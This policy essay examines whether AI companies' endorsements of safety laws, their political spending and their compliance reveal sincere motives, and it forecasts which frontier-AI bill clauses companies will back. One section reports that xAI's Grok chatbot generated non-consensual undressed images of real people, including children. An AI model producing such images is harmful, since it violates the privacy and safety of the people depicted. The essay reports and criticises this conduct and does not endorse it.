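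Legislators shouldn't necessarily exempt open-weight models from safety rules just because the rules also help companies that sell private models. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long warned about models that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. If a model would help someone start an epidemic, blocking its release protects both the public and Anthropic's sales. An evaluator could reduce the commercial advantage by assessing how much danger an open-weight model adds to what people can already download. Once a comparable Chinese model is freely available, blocking an American one does little for safety and mostly benefits companies that sell private models.

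## Do companies' spending and conduct match their endorsements?

Political spending mostly fits Anthropic's endorsements and conflicts with OpenAI's, although the money linked to OpenAI comes from its president and investors rather than the company. Public records can't yet show whether companies that endorsed a law obey it better than those that didn't.

Companies' spending and conduct are worth checking because an endorsement can cost little. Suppose a law would cost a company $10 million a year and already has a 90% chance of passing. If the company's support raises that chance to 91%, the endorsement costs it $100,000 a year on average. The goodwill of a governor or a committee chair could easily be worth more, so the company might endorse the law even while hoping it fails.

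Spending and compliance are better evidence than endorsements, but neither reveals a company's motive. A donation shows how much the donor wants a result, but a company that wants a law to hold back competitors would spend as readily as one that believes in the law. A company may comply only because it fears a penalty. We learn more when a company does something the law doesn't require, or fights a law similar to one it endorsed.

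### How companies influence policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly people from think tanks, universities and advocacy groups. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts identified each channel of influence as important.

| Channel | Interviews | What it involves |
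|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels and other direct contact |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research and promoting academics who already agree |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding unfavourable information and publicising good examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to admired executives and technical experts |
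| Media capture | 7 | Influencing officials through news coverage |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Money, speaking invitations and other favours |

When discussing agenda-setting, experts worried that companies' voluntary promises would become the template for regulation. They mentioned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its 2023 plan for managing dangerous models) and the commitments companies made to the White House that year. Their worry later proved correct with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish and follow a document much like the ones they had already written.

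That doesn't make SB 53 a case of capture. Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy against the public interest, so persuading legislators to pass a good law doesn't qualify. Most of their interviewees didn't think US AI policy was captured at the time.

The experts were more worried about weak rules than about rules that keep out competitors. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One of them, an economist, said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is consistent with the low estimates of what the state laws cost. A former congressional staffer thought that large companies might want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they could avoid further spending while competitors had to adopt those practices.

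Wei and colleagues also write that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This would matter a lot if it were true of the endorsements, but the researchers rely on other people's reporting and don't say how many companies do this. Their interviews are also limited, because the interviewer showed experts a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, and this may have prompted some answers. The researchers also didn't approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose models, so they heard about the companies' motives only from outsiders.

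*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, bribery, private meetings and hype about technology. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to draw up the list from news reports and earlier research. The researchers then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

We can't infer from the number 249 how common capture is. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection the researchers built while studying capture, and 75 came from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and only 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on the choice of articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They agreed on final labels after discussing their differences, but another team might well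 have agreed on different ones.

The labels also don't distinguish support for a law from opposition to it. The list defines lobbying as communication intended to influence decisions or create favourable positions. Both August 2024 letters on SB 1047 would count, although Anthropic's leaned towards the bill and OpenAI's opposed it. Another mechanism, "ethics washing", means posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action. We would have to know what a company did after endorsing a law before we could apply that label to the endorsement.

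Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't measure the extent of capture or its effect on laws. The Reuters articles they studied end in March 2025, before most of the endorsements discussed here. But they found many reports of companies disregarding existing laws on subjects such as privacy and copyright, or interpreting them contentiously. That is a good reason to look at compliance as well as lobbying.

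### Lobbying and trade associations

According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Federal lobbying reports are of limited help in judging endorsements because they list a client's total spending and the bills its lobbyists worked on, but not which side the lobbyists took. In 2025, Apple and Meta could have filed nearly identical reports about the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), even though Apple supported the bill and Meta fought it.

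We therefore have to rely on letters, leaks and reporting, which cover some companies better than others. For example, OpenAI asked California to accept the EU code in place of the state's own rules, and Meta reportedly offered to stop fighting KOSA in exchange for immunity from some lawsuits. We can't conclude that companies with no such stories behaved any better, because their lobbyists may just have been more discreet.

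Trade associations make it harder to tell whether a company's conduct matches its endorsements. One congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Other interviewees said that larger corporations may have more control over what the associations decide. A company can therefore get credit for endorsing a law while leaving its association to weaken or block it. NetChoice asked Governor Newsom to veto AB 1043 in the same month that Google and Meta announced their support for it. We don't know whether the two companies argued against the veto request inside the association.

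An endorsement can still seriously weaken an association's campaign. One expert called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to an industry that seems to agree. Once OpenAI and Anthropic had backed the Illinois bill, TechNet could hardly present opposition to audits there as the view of the whole industry. By backing it, the two companies gave up an argument that had worked in California and New York and was probably worth more to them than the $100,000 in the example above. Endorsements that break with an industry association are better evidence of what a company wants than endorsements that match the rest of the industry.

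### Whose campaign money is it?

Most of the AI money in the 2026 elections went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate their spending with candidates. Experts in only four of the early 2024 interviews had identified donations and gifts as an important channel, though another expert expected them to become one.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two main super PAC networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Each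 network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own money plays a smaller part in these networks than news reports often suggest. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes Leading the Future as funded by OpenAI's president and investors, not by OpenAI itself. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million of his own money.

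| Company | Company's own money | Its leaders' own money | Does it match the endorsements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, barred from election use | Amodei gave Public First $1 million | Yes, both favour stronger rules |
| OpenAI | Not named as a donor to Leading the Future | Brockman is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors | Brockman's money works against state laws that OpenAI supports |
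| Google and Meta | Both back committees active in California's state elections | No comparable donations reported | Hard to tell |

Anthropic's condition may not prevent its gift from increasing election spending. Suppose a group has $15 million and plans to spend $10 million on policy campaigns and $5 million on elections. If a company then gives it $10 million for policy work only, the group could use the gift for its policy campaigns and spend its own $15 million on elections. The gift would triple the group's election spending even though the group met the company's condition. It is unknown whether anything like this happened at Public First, and it would depend on how the nonprofit and the super PACs share their money.

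Anthropic and Amodei spent money supporting the laws the company has endorsed. This makes it less likely that Anthropic secretly wanted those laws to fail. But the spending doesn't show whether Anthropic believes in the rules or expects them to hurt its competitors, since a company with either motive would pay to see them passed.

OpenAI's case is more awkward. In June 2026, its policy agenda supported New York's RAISE Act. That month, Assemblymember Alex Bores, the act's lead sponsor, ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, according to Stan, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

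The simplest explanation is that Brockman and OpenAI's policy staff disagree. He is also only one of several large donors, so he may not have chosen the network's targets. But the two positions could be part of the same strategy. By June, New York had weakened and passed the RAISE Act, so defeating Bores couldn't affect that law, but it could keep him from writing a stricter one in Congress and warn other legislators against trying. Sledge traces this approach to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a large fund to punish its industry's opponents and reward its supporters. A company that has accepted a mild law to avoid a strict one would benefit from such a warning.

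There is no evidence that OpenAI planned it this way, and the company's position has moved further since. The network's aim of overriding state laws resembles what OpenAI requested in March 2025, before it took up "reverse federalism". In November 2026 Brockman signed OpenAI's proposal for limits on how capable AI may become, which is hard to reconcile with supporting a network that wants light regulation. He may have changed his mind after June, but we can't tell from donations he made before then.

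Meta and Google have concentrated on state politics. Politico reports that super PACs they back had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May 2026. This is corporate money, so it should be better evidence of what the companies want than Brockman's donations are of what OpenAI wants. But state legislators vote on many subjects, including age checks, data centres and taxes. A company might support a candidate for backing AB 1043, for opposing a chatbot bill, or because it expected the candidate to win. Comparing the candidates' votes on these bills would help, but would leave out the other subjects that matter to the companies.

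The available records are also less complete than they should be. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, notes that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Public filings may name such corporations without revealing who is behind them. A watchdog group alleges that the arrangement breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to a request for comment.

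### What the money achieved

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to technology writer Molly White's tracker. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) notes that most of the spending came before November. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) gives a figure of $250 million, which also includes cryptocurrency groups.

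By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) for or against Bores. Stan's figures for the same race add up to about $23 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped defeat a legislator it opposed, but the winner didn't want light rules either. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

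The networks were more cautious after that. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

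Super PACs can report impressive records by backing candidates in safe seats. A committee that backs 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning should expect 19 victories, even if its advertisements don't change any votes. White found that AI and cryptocurrency groups won all of their safe races, while most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Supporting safe candidates can still be useful, since a newly elected member may be more willing to meet a group that helped, but election results don't measure that influence.

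The election results are weak evidence of what voters think of laws like SB 53. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises opposition to data centres, which helped Democrats in several important races. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity prices may have no opinion about independent audits.

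The spending shows that some people in the industry cared enough about AI rules to pay tens of millions of dollars. But that isn't much for companies of this size. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $79 million in about 14 hours. Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million left. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. His remark was about whether the spending worked, so it doesn't show whether he objected to its purpose.

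### Compliance with the Take It Down Act

The FTC began enforcing the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal rule on May 19, 2026. It also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them.

The FTC had already written to 15 major platforms to remind them of their obligations under the law and the penalties for breaking it. The recipients included seven of the eight large endorsers discussed earlier: Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Snap, TikTok and X. Roblox, the eighth, wasn't on the list. Receiving a letter didn't necessarily mean a company had done anything wrong.

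About a week later, the FTC warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they appeared to be breaking the law because they gave victims no way to request an image's removal. In its template for these letters, the FTC states that they are not "a formal determination" that a company has broken the law, but it advises recipients to comply immediately.

None of these announcements accuses a large endorser of breaking the Act, but that doesn't show that the endorsers are complying well. An agency with limited staff will probably start with companies that have no removal process at all, because that is easy to prove. Investigators would need records of when victims made valid requests and when the images came down to show that Meta or TikTok is missing the deadline. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report platforms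 that hadn't acted after 48 hours, so the agency was still gathering this kind of evidence.

A fair comparison of platforms needs the number of valid requests each received and the share it handled on time, because complaint totals alone would be misleading. Suppose a large platform receives 200,000 valid requests a year and misses the deadline for 1% of them, while a small forum receives 20 and misses it for five. The platform would have 400 times as many late removals (2,000 versus five), even though a request to the forum would be 25 times as likely to miss the deadline.

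Even with those figures, it would be hard to tell what endorsement adds. Most of the largest social platforms endorsed the Act, so there are few similar companies to compare them with. Large platforms also had reporting systems before the law. If they were faster than small forums, the difference could come from their size, their earlier investments or their convictions.

### X, Grok and the Minnesota ban

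X's conduct is a clearer test, because a similar law later affected its owner's AI products. X endorsed the Take It Down Act in April 2025. Around the end of that year, Grok, the chatbot from Musk's xAI, was producing images that put real people, including children, in bikinis or otherwise undressed them without their consent. After the trend began, Musk promoted it by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini, according to Masnick (2026) on the technology blog Techdirt. Musk later warned that people who misused Grok would "suffer consequences".

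This doesn't mean that X broke the law it had endorsed. The removal duty hadn't started yet, and a picture of someone in a bikini may not count as an intimate image under the Act. Police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. But the episode undercuts the idea that X endorsed the law out of a general commitment to preventing such images, because a company with that commitment would have stopped its own group's chatbot from making them, whatever the law required.

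Minnesota then passed a law against "nudification" technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Musk's companies had accepted the Take It Down Act, which mainly puts duties on people who publish images and platforms that host them, but they fought Minnesota's law, which applies to the tool. That fits the joint letter X signed in April 2025, which blamed people who misuse AI. In July 2026 xAI also sued a Grok user over abusive images while facing lawsuits over such images itself.

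xAI may still be right about Minnesota's law. Masnick, who thinks Grok's conduct deserves public shunning, calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and considers the lawsuit a good one. A company can sincerely oppose a badly written law against something it condemns. If the law's breadth were xAI's only objection, the company should be willing to support a narrower ban that would still apply to Grok, but we can't tell from the lawsuit alone whether it would.

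### Safety frameworks under SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. On December 19, 2025, 13 days before the law took effect, it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control over a model, and describes how the company would reduce these risks and respond to an incident.

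Publishing first is weak evidence that an endorsement is sincere. Anthropic had been publishing safety plans since 2023, so it had relatively little left to write. A competitor that published on December 31 would have complied just as well. It would be more informative to know whether a company follows its framework when doing so delays a valuable product.

Counting breaches of these frameworks wouldn't rank companies fairly either, because SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise. Suppose one developer promises to test whether every new model can help with biological weapons at least 30 days before release, and another promises to test "where appropriate". If both test ten days before release, only the first has broken its promise, because the second promised less. A useful comparison would have to judge both how demanding each framework is and whether the company followed it, and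 SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to do that.

The security incidents of July 2026 offer a better comparison because they tested what companies would do beyond the law's requirements. SB 53 didn't require OpenAI, for example, to disclose its incident. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed their incidents publicly, although Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 before it passed, OpenAI had supported it only afterwards, and Meta isn't among its known supporters.

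Meta may have been following its competitors' example, and some of the affected organisations might have revealed the break-ins anyway. Three companies and one series of incidents are too few to rule out that endorsers are generally more open. But anyone using the endorsements to predict which of these companies would disclose an incident would probably have been wrong about Meta.

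## What do endorsements predict about future rules for frontier AI?

An endorsement might help us predict whether a bill will pass, what it will contain, what the company will back next, and how the company will behave under the law. It can be a good guide to one of these and useless for another. Microsoft, Apple, Snap and several other companies back the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which still isn't law. Philip Morris got the tobacco law it wanted and later sued the agency that enforced it. For AI laws, public records can't yet show whether endorsers comply better than other companies, so predictions about compliance are mostly guesswork. Endorsements are better at predicting what a bill will contain and what a company will back next, particularly when they concern specific clauses.

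### How much one endorsement should change your mind

Suppose you think there is one chance in four that a company is convinced a safety bill is right, and three in four that it cares only about convenience. Those are odds of 1 to 3. The company then endorses the bill. To update the odds, multiply them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a convinced company endorses ÷ chance that an unconvinced one does)

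Suppose there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a company is convinced. If the law costs little, a convinced company might endorse it 90% of the time and an unconvinced one 80% of the time. An endorsement then multiplies the odds by 90/80, or 1.125, which raises the chance that the company is convinced only to 27%. If the law is costly, the figures might be 60% and 10%. An endorsement then multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the chance to 67%.

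The same sums are easier to follow with 40 imaginary companies, of which ten are convinced.

| | Cheap law | Costly law |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced companies that endorse | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Unconvinced companies that endorse | 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Convinced companies among the endorsers | 9 of 33 (27%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Convinced companies among the rest | 1 of 7 (14%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

As the last row shows, nearly every company endorses a law that costs little to comply with, so a refusal to endorse one is much more informative than an endorsement.

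Nobody has measured these percentages for a real company. The calculation is still useful because to do it, we have to ask how likely a cynical company would have been to do the same thing. OpenAI backed SB 53 about eight months after it became law. A cynical company would have done that almost as readily as a sincere one, so the ratio is close to 1. Anthropic's August 2024 letter on SB 1047 did not endorse the bill, but its ratio should be higher because a cynical company would probably have kept quiet.

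Several endorsements count as separate evidence only if they are independent. Two independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 6, would turn odds of 1 to 3 into 12 to 1. But a company that has decided to back one template will back each law copied from it for the same reason. OpenAI supports the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and Anthropic helped to pass all three, as Amodei wrote in June 2026. The third endorsement is informative mainly because the Illinois law added yearly audits.

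### Whether business support helps a bill pass

Unlike most legislatures, those of Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record which side lobbyists take on each bill. *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) used these records to compare organisations' positions with the bills' outcomes. The positions predicted the outcomes, and opposition predicted them better than support did. Lobbying strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it didn't win over the members of the committees that handled them.

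These are correlations, and organisations choose which bills to support. X, for example, endorsed the Take It Down Act less than three weeks before the House passed it. If many companies endorse bills that are already close to passing, their support will appear to help bills that would have passed anyway.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which legislators get lobbied. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four experiments, with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, that tested whether lobbyists' policy expertise influences legislators. They found no effect. This doesn't contradict Butler and Miller, since a lobbyist who can't change a legislator's mind may still keep a bill off the schedule. It also leaves open whether a public endorsement from a famous company works better than a briefing.

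If companies' opposition affects a bill more than their support does, a company may help a bill most by no longer opposing it. Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA in June 2026, and a Senate committee approved the bill unanimously that August. The timing is only weak evidence that Meta's change helped, because the Senate had already passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 while Meta opposed it.

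Neither study covers Congress, and neither provides much evidence about governors, who decided the outcome of SB 1047 and reshaped New York's law. In Congress, the companies' requests haven't yet produced a frontier law. OpenAI backed the audits in the FRONTIER Act on September 15. Two days later, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In early December, VandeHei and Allen noted that no new law had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's essay on slowing down.

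### What forecasters expect from Congress

A prediction market on whether the United States will enact an AI safety law by the end of 2026 implied a 13% chance on May 30, according to Miller (2026) in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. A few days later, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* on ClearMarket showed 9%. Total trading stayed at about $99,000, so it took very little money to move the price. Struct's page on the same market listed only 597 traders.

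The market's question also differs slightly from ours. A law counts if it bans the creation or release of particular AI systems, limits how developers train them, or bars AI from certain uses. A law that required only audits and incident reports would therefore not count, but a ban on one kind of customer-service chatbot presumably would. Both prices predate the July incidents and the November elections. The traders were probably right about 2026, since Congress has only a few weeks left, but their prices are little help in predicting 2027.

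Two academics who spoke to Stanton disagree about how likely the parties are to cooperate on AI regulation in the next Congress. Steven Cohen, of Columbia University, expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. He thinks a bipartisan approach is possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, of the University of Michigan, thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may cooperate.

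Cohen's forecast seems the safer one. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so dozens of Republicans would have to vote to override. A federal frontier law in 2027 is possible but less likely than not, and companies' endorsements should raise the odds only slightly. They might matter more if they persuaded the president, who has already signed a voluntary accord with most of the same companies.

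### What support predicts about a bill's contents

Companies often offer support in exchange for particular wording. *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?*, which draws on research into state laws on electronic waste, calls this "constructive lobbying". The lobbyist offers a legislator money or information to help pass a modified version of a bill, instead of trying to defeat it. Legislators tend to trust a lobbyist who does this more than one who only objects. When a company says it could support a bill, we should therefore expect the next draft to move towards the company's position, as happened with SB 1119, California's law on children and chatbots.

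Companies can also put an idea on the agenda without controlling what becomes of it. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies on September 12, 2026. The next day, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions so far. He wanted a law requiring them at every company, and by early December he had introduced his own bill, the MONITOR Act.

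*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this federal proposal with two others: a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have outsiders evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
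| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Distinctive rule | Government safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow | Approval needed before any release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act resembles what Amodei has been asking for, except that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, which no developer has asked for. The companies' requests predicted the subjects of these bills fairly well but predicted the terms poorly, especially on preemption, which was part of every serious federal proposal in the summer.

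A forecast based on a company's stated principles can overestimate how strict its draft legislation will be. Anthropic's June framework would have let the government block models that posed a significant risk, but its leaked draft bill required an imminent one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic soon said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

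### Do companies back what they already do?

A simple forecasting rule is that companies back laws that require what they already do. This fits Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and most of the platforms that endorsed the Take It Down Act. A second rule is that companies back duties as long as no outsider gets to decide whether their precautions are good enough. Both rules are tested on harder cases in the table.

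| Case | "Backs what it already does" | "Avoids outside judgement" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on the safety plans in SB 1047 | Support | Opposition | Opposed the bill |
| OpenAI and Anthropic on yearly audits in Illinois | Opposition | Support | Supported the bill |
| Meta on power to block releases | Opposition | Opposition | Rejected it |
| Anthropic on power to block releases | Opposition | Opposition | Asked for it |
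| Google and OpenAI on evaluations every four months in Massachusetts | Opposition | Opposition | Apparently opposed |
| Anthropic on the same evaluations | Opposition | Opposition | Apparently in favour |

The first rule wrongly predicts support in one case and opposition in another. OpenAI already had a safety plan when it opposed SB 1047, which would have let a court decide whether the plan was adequate. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a new duty. The second rule correctly predicts this, because auditors there only check a company against its own framework.

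In the newest case, a proposal in the Massachusetts senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the proposal, presumably because Anthropic wants the stricter rule. OpenAI's earlier endorsement of audits in Illinois was evidently not an endorsement of audits in general.

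Anthropic's request for a government power to block releases breaks both rules. Anthropic has delayed releases voluntarily, but a company that delays its own model can change its mind, and a government order takes that choice away. A law would add less than it seems to if developers already wait for the government's approval. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration does now.

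The second rule fits OpenAI, Google and Meta well but Anthropic badly, at least judging by Amodei's essays. The leaked draft fits the rule better, because it would have made the blocking power hard to use. The rule was also made to fit cases whose outcomes we already know, so it needs testing on new bills.

Even a good method of predicting endorsements can fail when circumstances change. A forecaster who relied on OpenAI's record up to 2025 would have predicted more requests for preemption and voluntary testing, but not its support for audits. Anthropic gave more warning that its position might change. In June, Amodei wrote that AI systems might soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and might then need tougher rules than he was proposing. Three months later he asked for a slower pace of AI development. He still thinks that stopping or pausing development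 is neither feasible nor desirable, so Anthropic is unlikely to back a moratorium soon.

### A forecast for each clause

The percentages in the next table are rough judgements based on the companies' records. Each is the chance that, by the end of 2027, at least two of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI endorse a named American bill on frontier models that contains the clause. An endorsement counts only if the company makes it before the bill becomes law and doesn't ask legislators to remove the clause.

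| Clause | Likely backers | Likely conditions | Chance | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | All but perhaps Meta | Companies write their own frameworks and can withhold trade secrets | 95% | OpenAI or Anthropic opposes a bill much like SB 53 |
| Incident reports | Anthropic, OpenAI, probably Google | Narrow definition of an incident | 90% | Either of the first two opposes reporting break-ins by unreleased models |
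| Yearly audits | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Auditors check the company's own framework | 75% | Google or OpenAI endorses frequent reviews of whether precautions are adequate |
| Monitoring of models in training | OpenAI, Anthropic | Covers every frontier developer | 50% | OpenAI opposes a bill containing its own August proposal |
| Power to block releases | Anthropic, possibly OpenAI | Only for catastrophic risks, with a fixed procedure | 35% | Anthropic opposes all three December proposals, or Meta backs one |
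| Licensing of models | Possibly Microsoft | One federal regulator | 10% | Two developers endorse the MONITOR Act's approval rule |
| New liability for catastrophes | Possibly Anthropic | Only if a poor safety plan contributed | 10% | OpenAI or Google endorses the SAFE AI Act with its liability section |
| Private suits over catastrophes | None | Not applicable | 3% | Any developer endorses a frontier bill with this right |

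The first two clauses are safe predictions because companies have already endorsed laws that contain them. The remaining argument is over details such as reporting deadlines. Pielemeier and colleagues note that Anthropic's framework allows 15 days to report the theft of a model's weights. Under its leaked draft, an outside evaluator who found an imminent danger would have only 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic will probably ask for longer deadlines for developers, but it accepted 72 hours in Illinois, so a short deadline probably won't stop it from supporting a bill.

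The companies differ over who chooses the auditor. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random, which would stop a developer from choosing a lenient one. Google prefers established audit firms and wants procedural protections for the companies they audit. A bill with random assignment would therefore test Google's support for audits better than another copy of the Illinois law would.

The revised FRONTIER Act is a good test of OpenAI's motives because it keeps outside evaluation but no longer preempts stronger state laws. If OpenAI endorses the revised bill, it probably did want outside evaluation. If OpenAI loses interest, preemption was probably a large part of the appeal.

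A clause giving someone the power to block releases is the hardest to forecast. OpenAI's proposed limits on capability imply that somebody could block a release, but the company hasn't said who. Google prefers that developers certify themselves. Anthropic would almost certainly endorse some bill with this power, so the forecast mostly depends on whether OpenAI would too.

Liability and private suits are at the bottom of this forecast because companies have consistently resisted them. OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, which allows private suits, but the final version allows fewer than the June version, and the bill concerns children rather than catastrophes. Amodei wants to preserve existing liability, which is a weaker commitment than supporting new liability. A major disaster would probably change this part of the forecast more than any other, because legislators would stop asking whether companies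 agreed.

### How legislators can make support more informative

Legislators could learn much more from companies by asking about specific clauses while the wording can still change. OpenAI's letter on SB 1119, dated the same day as the final amendments, doesn't show which parts of the June version the company would have accepted. If a committee had asked in June for a written answer on each clause, we would know whether OpenAI accepted the right to sue before legislators narrowed it or only after.

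The most useful question to ask the company is whether it would prefer the clause to no law at all. A company that endorses the clause only to avoid something worse would have to say no, dodge the question or lie. It might well lie, but reporters and rivals could later check a specific written answer against its lobbying and draft bills, as they did with Anthropic's draft.

A committee could also ask companies to rank two possible laws and the option of passing neither. The first law would have outsiders judge whether each company's precautions are adequate, and would leave state laws in force. The second would require only disclosure and would preempt state laws. A company that wants safety rules should rank the first law above passing neither, even if it also likes the second. A company that favors the second law but would rather have neither than the first mainly wants to preempt state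 laws. In the earlier calculation, a cynical company might be 80% likely to praise a bill in general but only 10% likely to accept the first law in writing.

Trade associations and their largest members should get the same questions. Google and Meta both backed AB 1043, an age-check law, but NetChoice, a trade association they belong to, asked for a veto. If asked, the two companies would have had to say whether they agreed with NetChoice.

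A company asked early may exaggerate its objections to win concessions, as Broockman warned. If Butler and Miller are right that opposition keeps bills off the agenda, publishing the objections could also help block a good bill. Committees can limit both problems by giving every company the same deadline, publishing all the answers together, and asking safety groups and smaller developers as well. They should also publish which questions each company left unanswered, because a company that praises a bill but won't answer a question about its main clause probably objects to that clause.

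A committee could start by asking all five companies the same questions about the three December proposals, which share a structure but differ on licensing, liability and who does the testing. No developer has yet endorsed any of the three by name, and Democrats take control of Congress in January. If the committee sent its questions now, it could have the answers before anyone started bargaining over the text.
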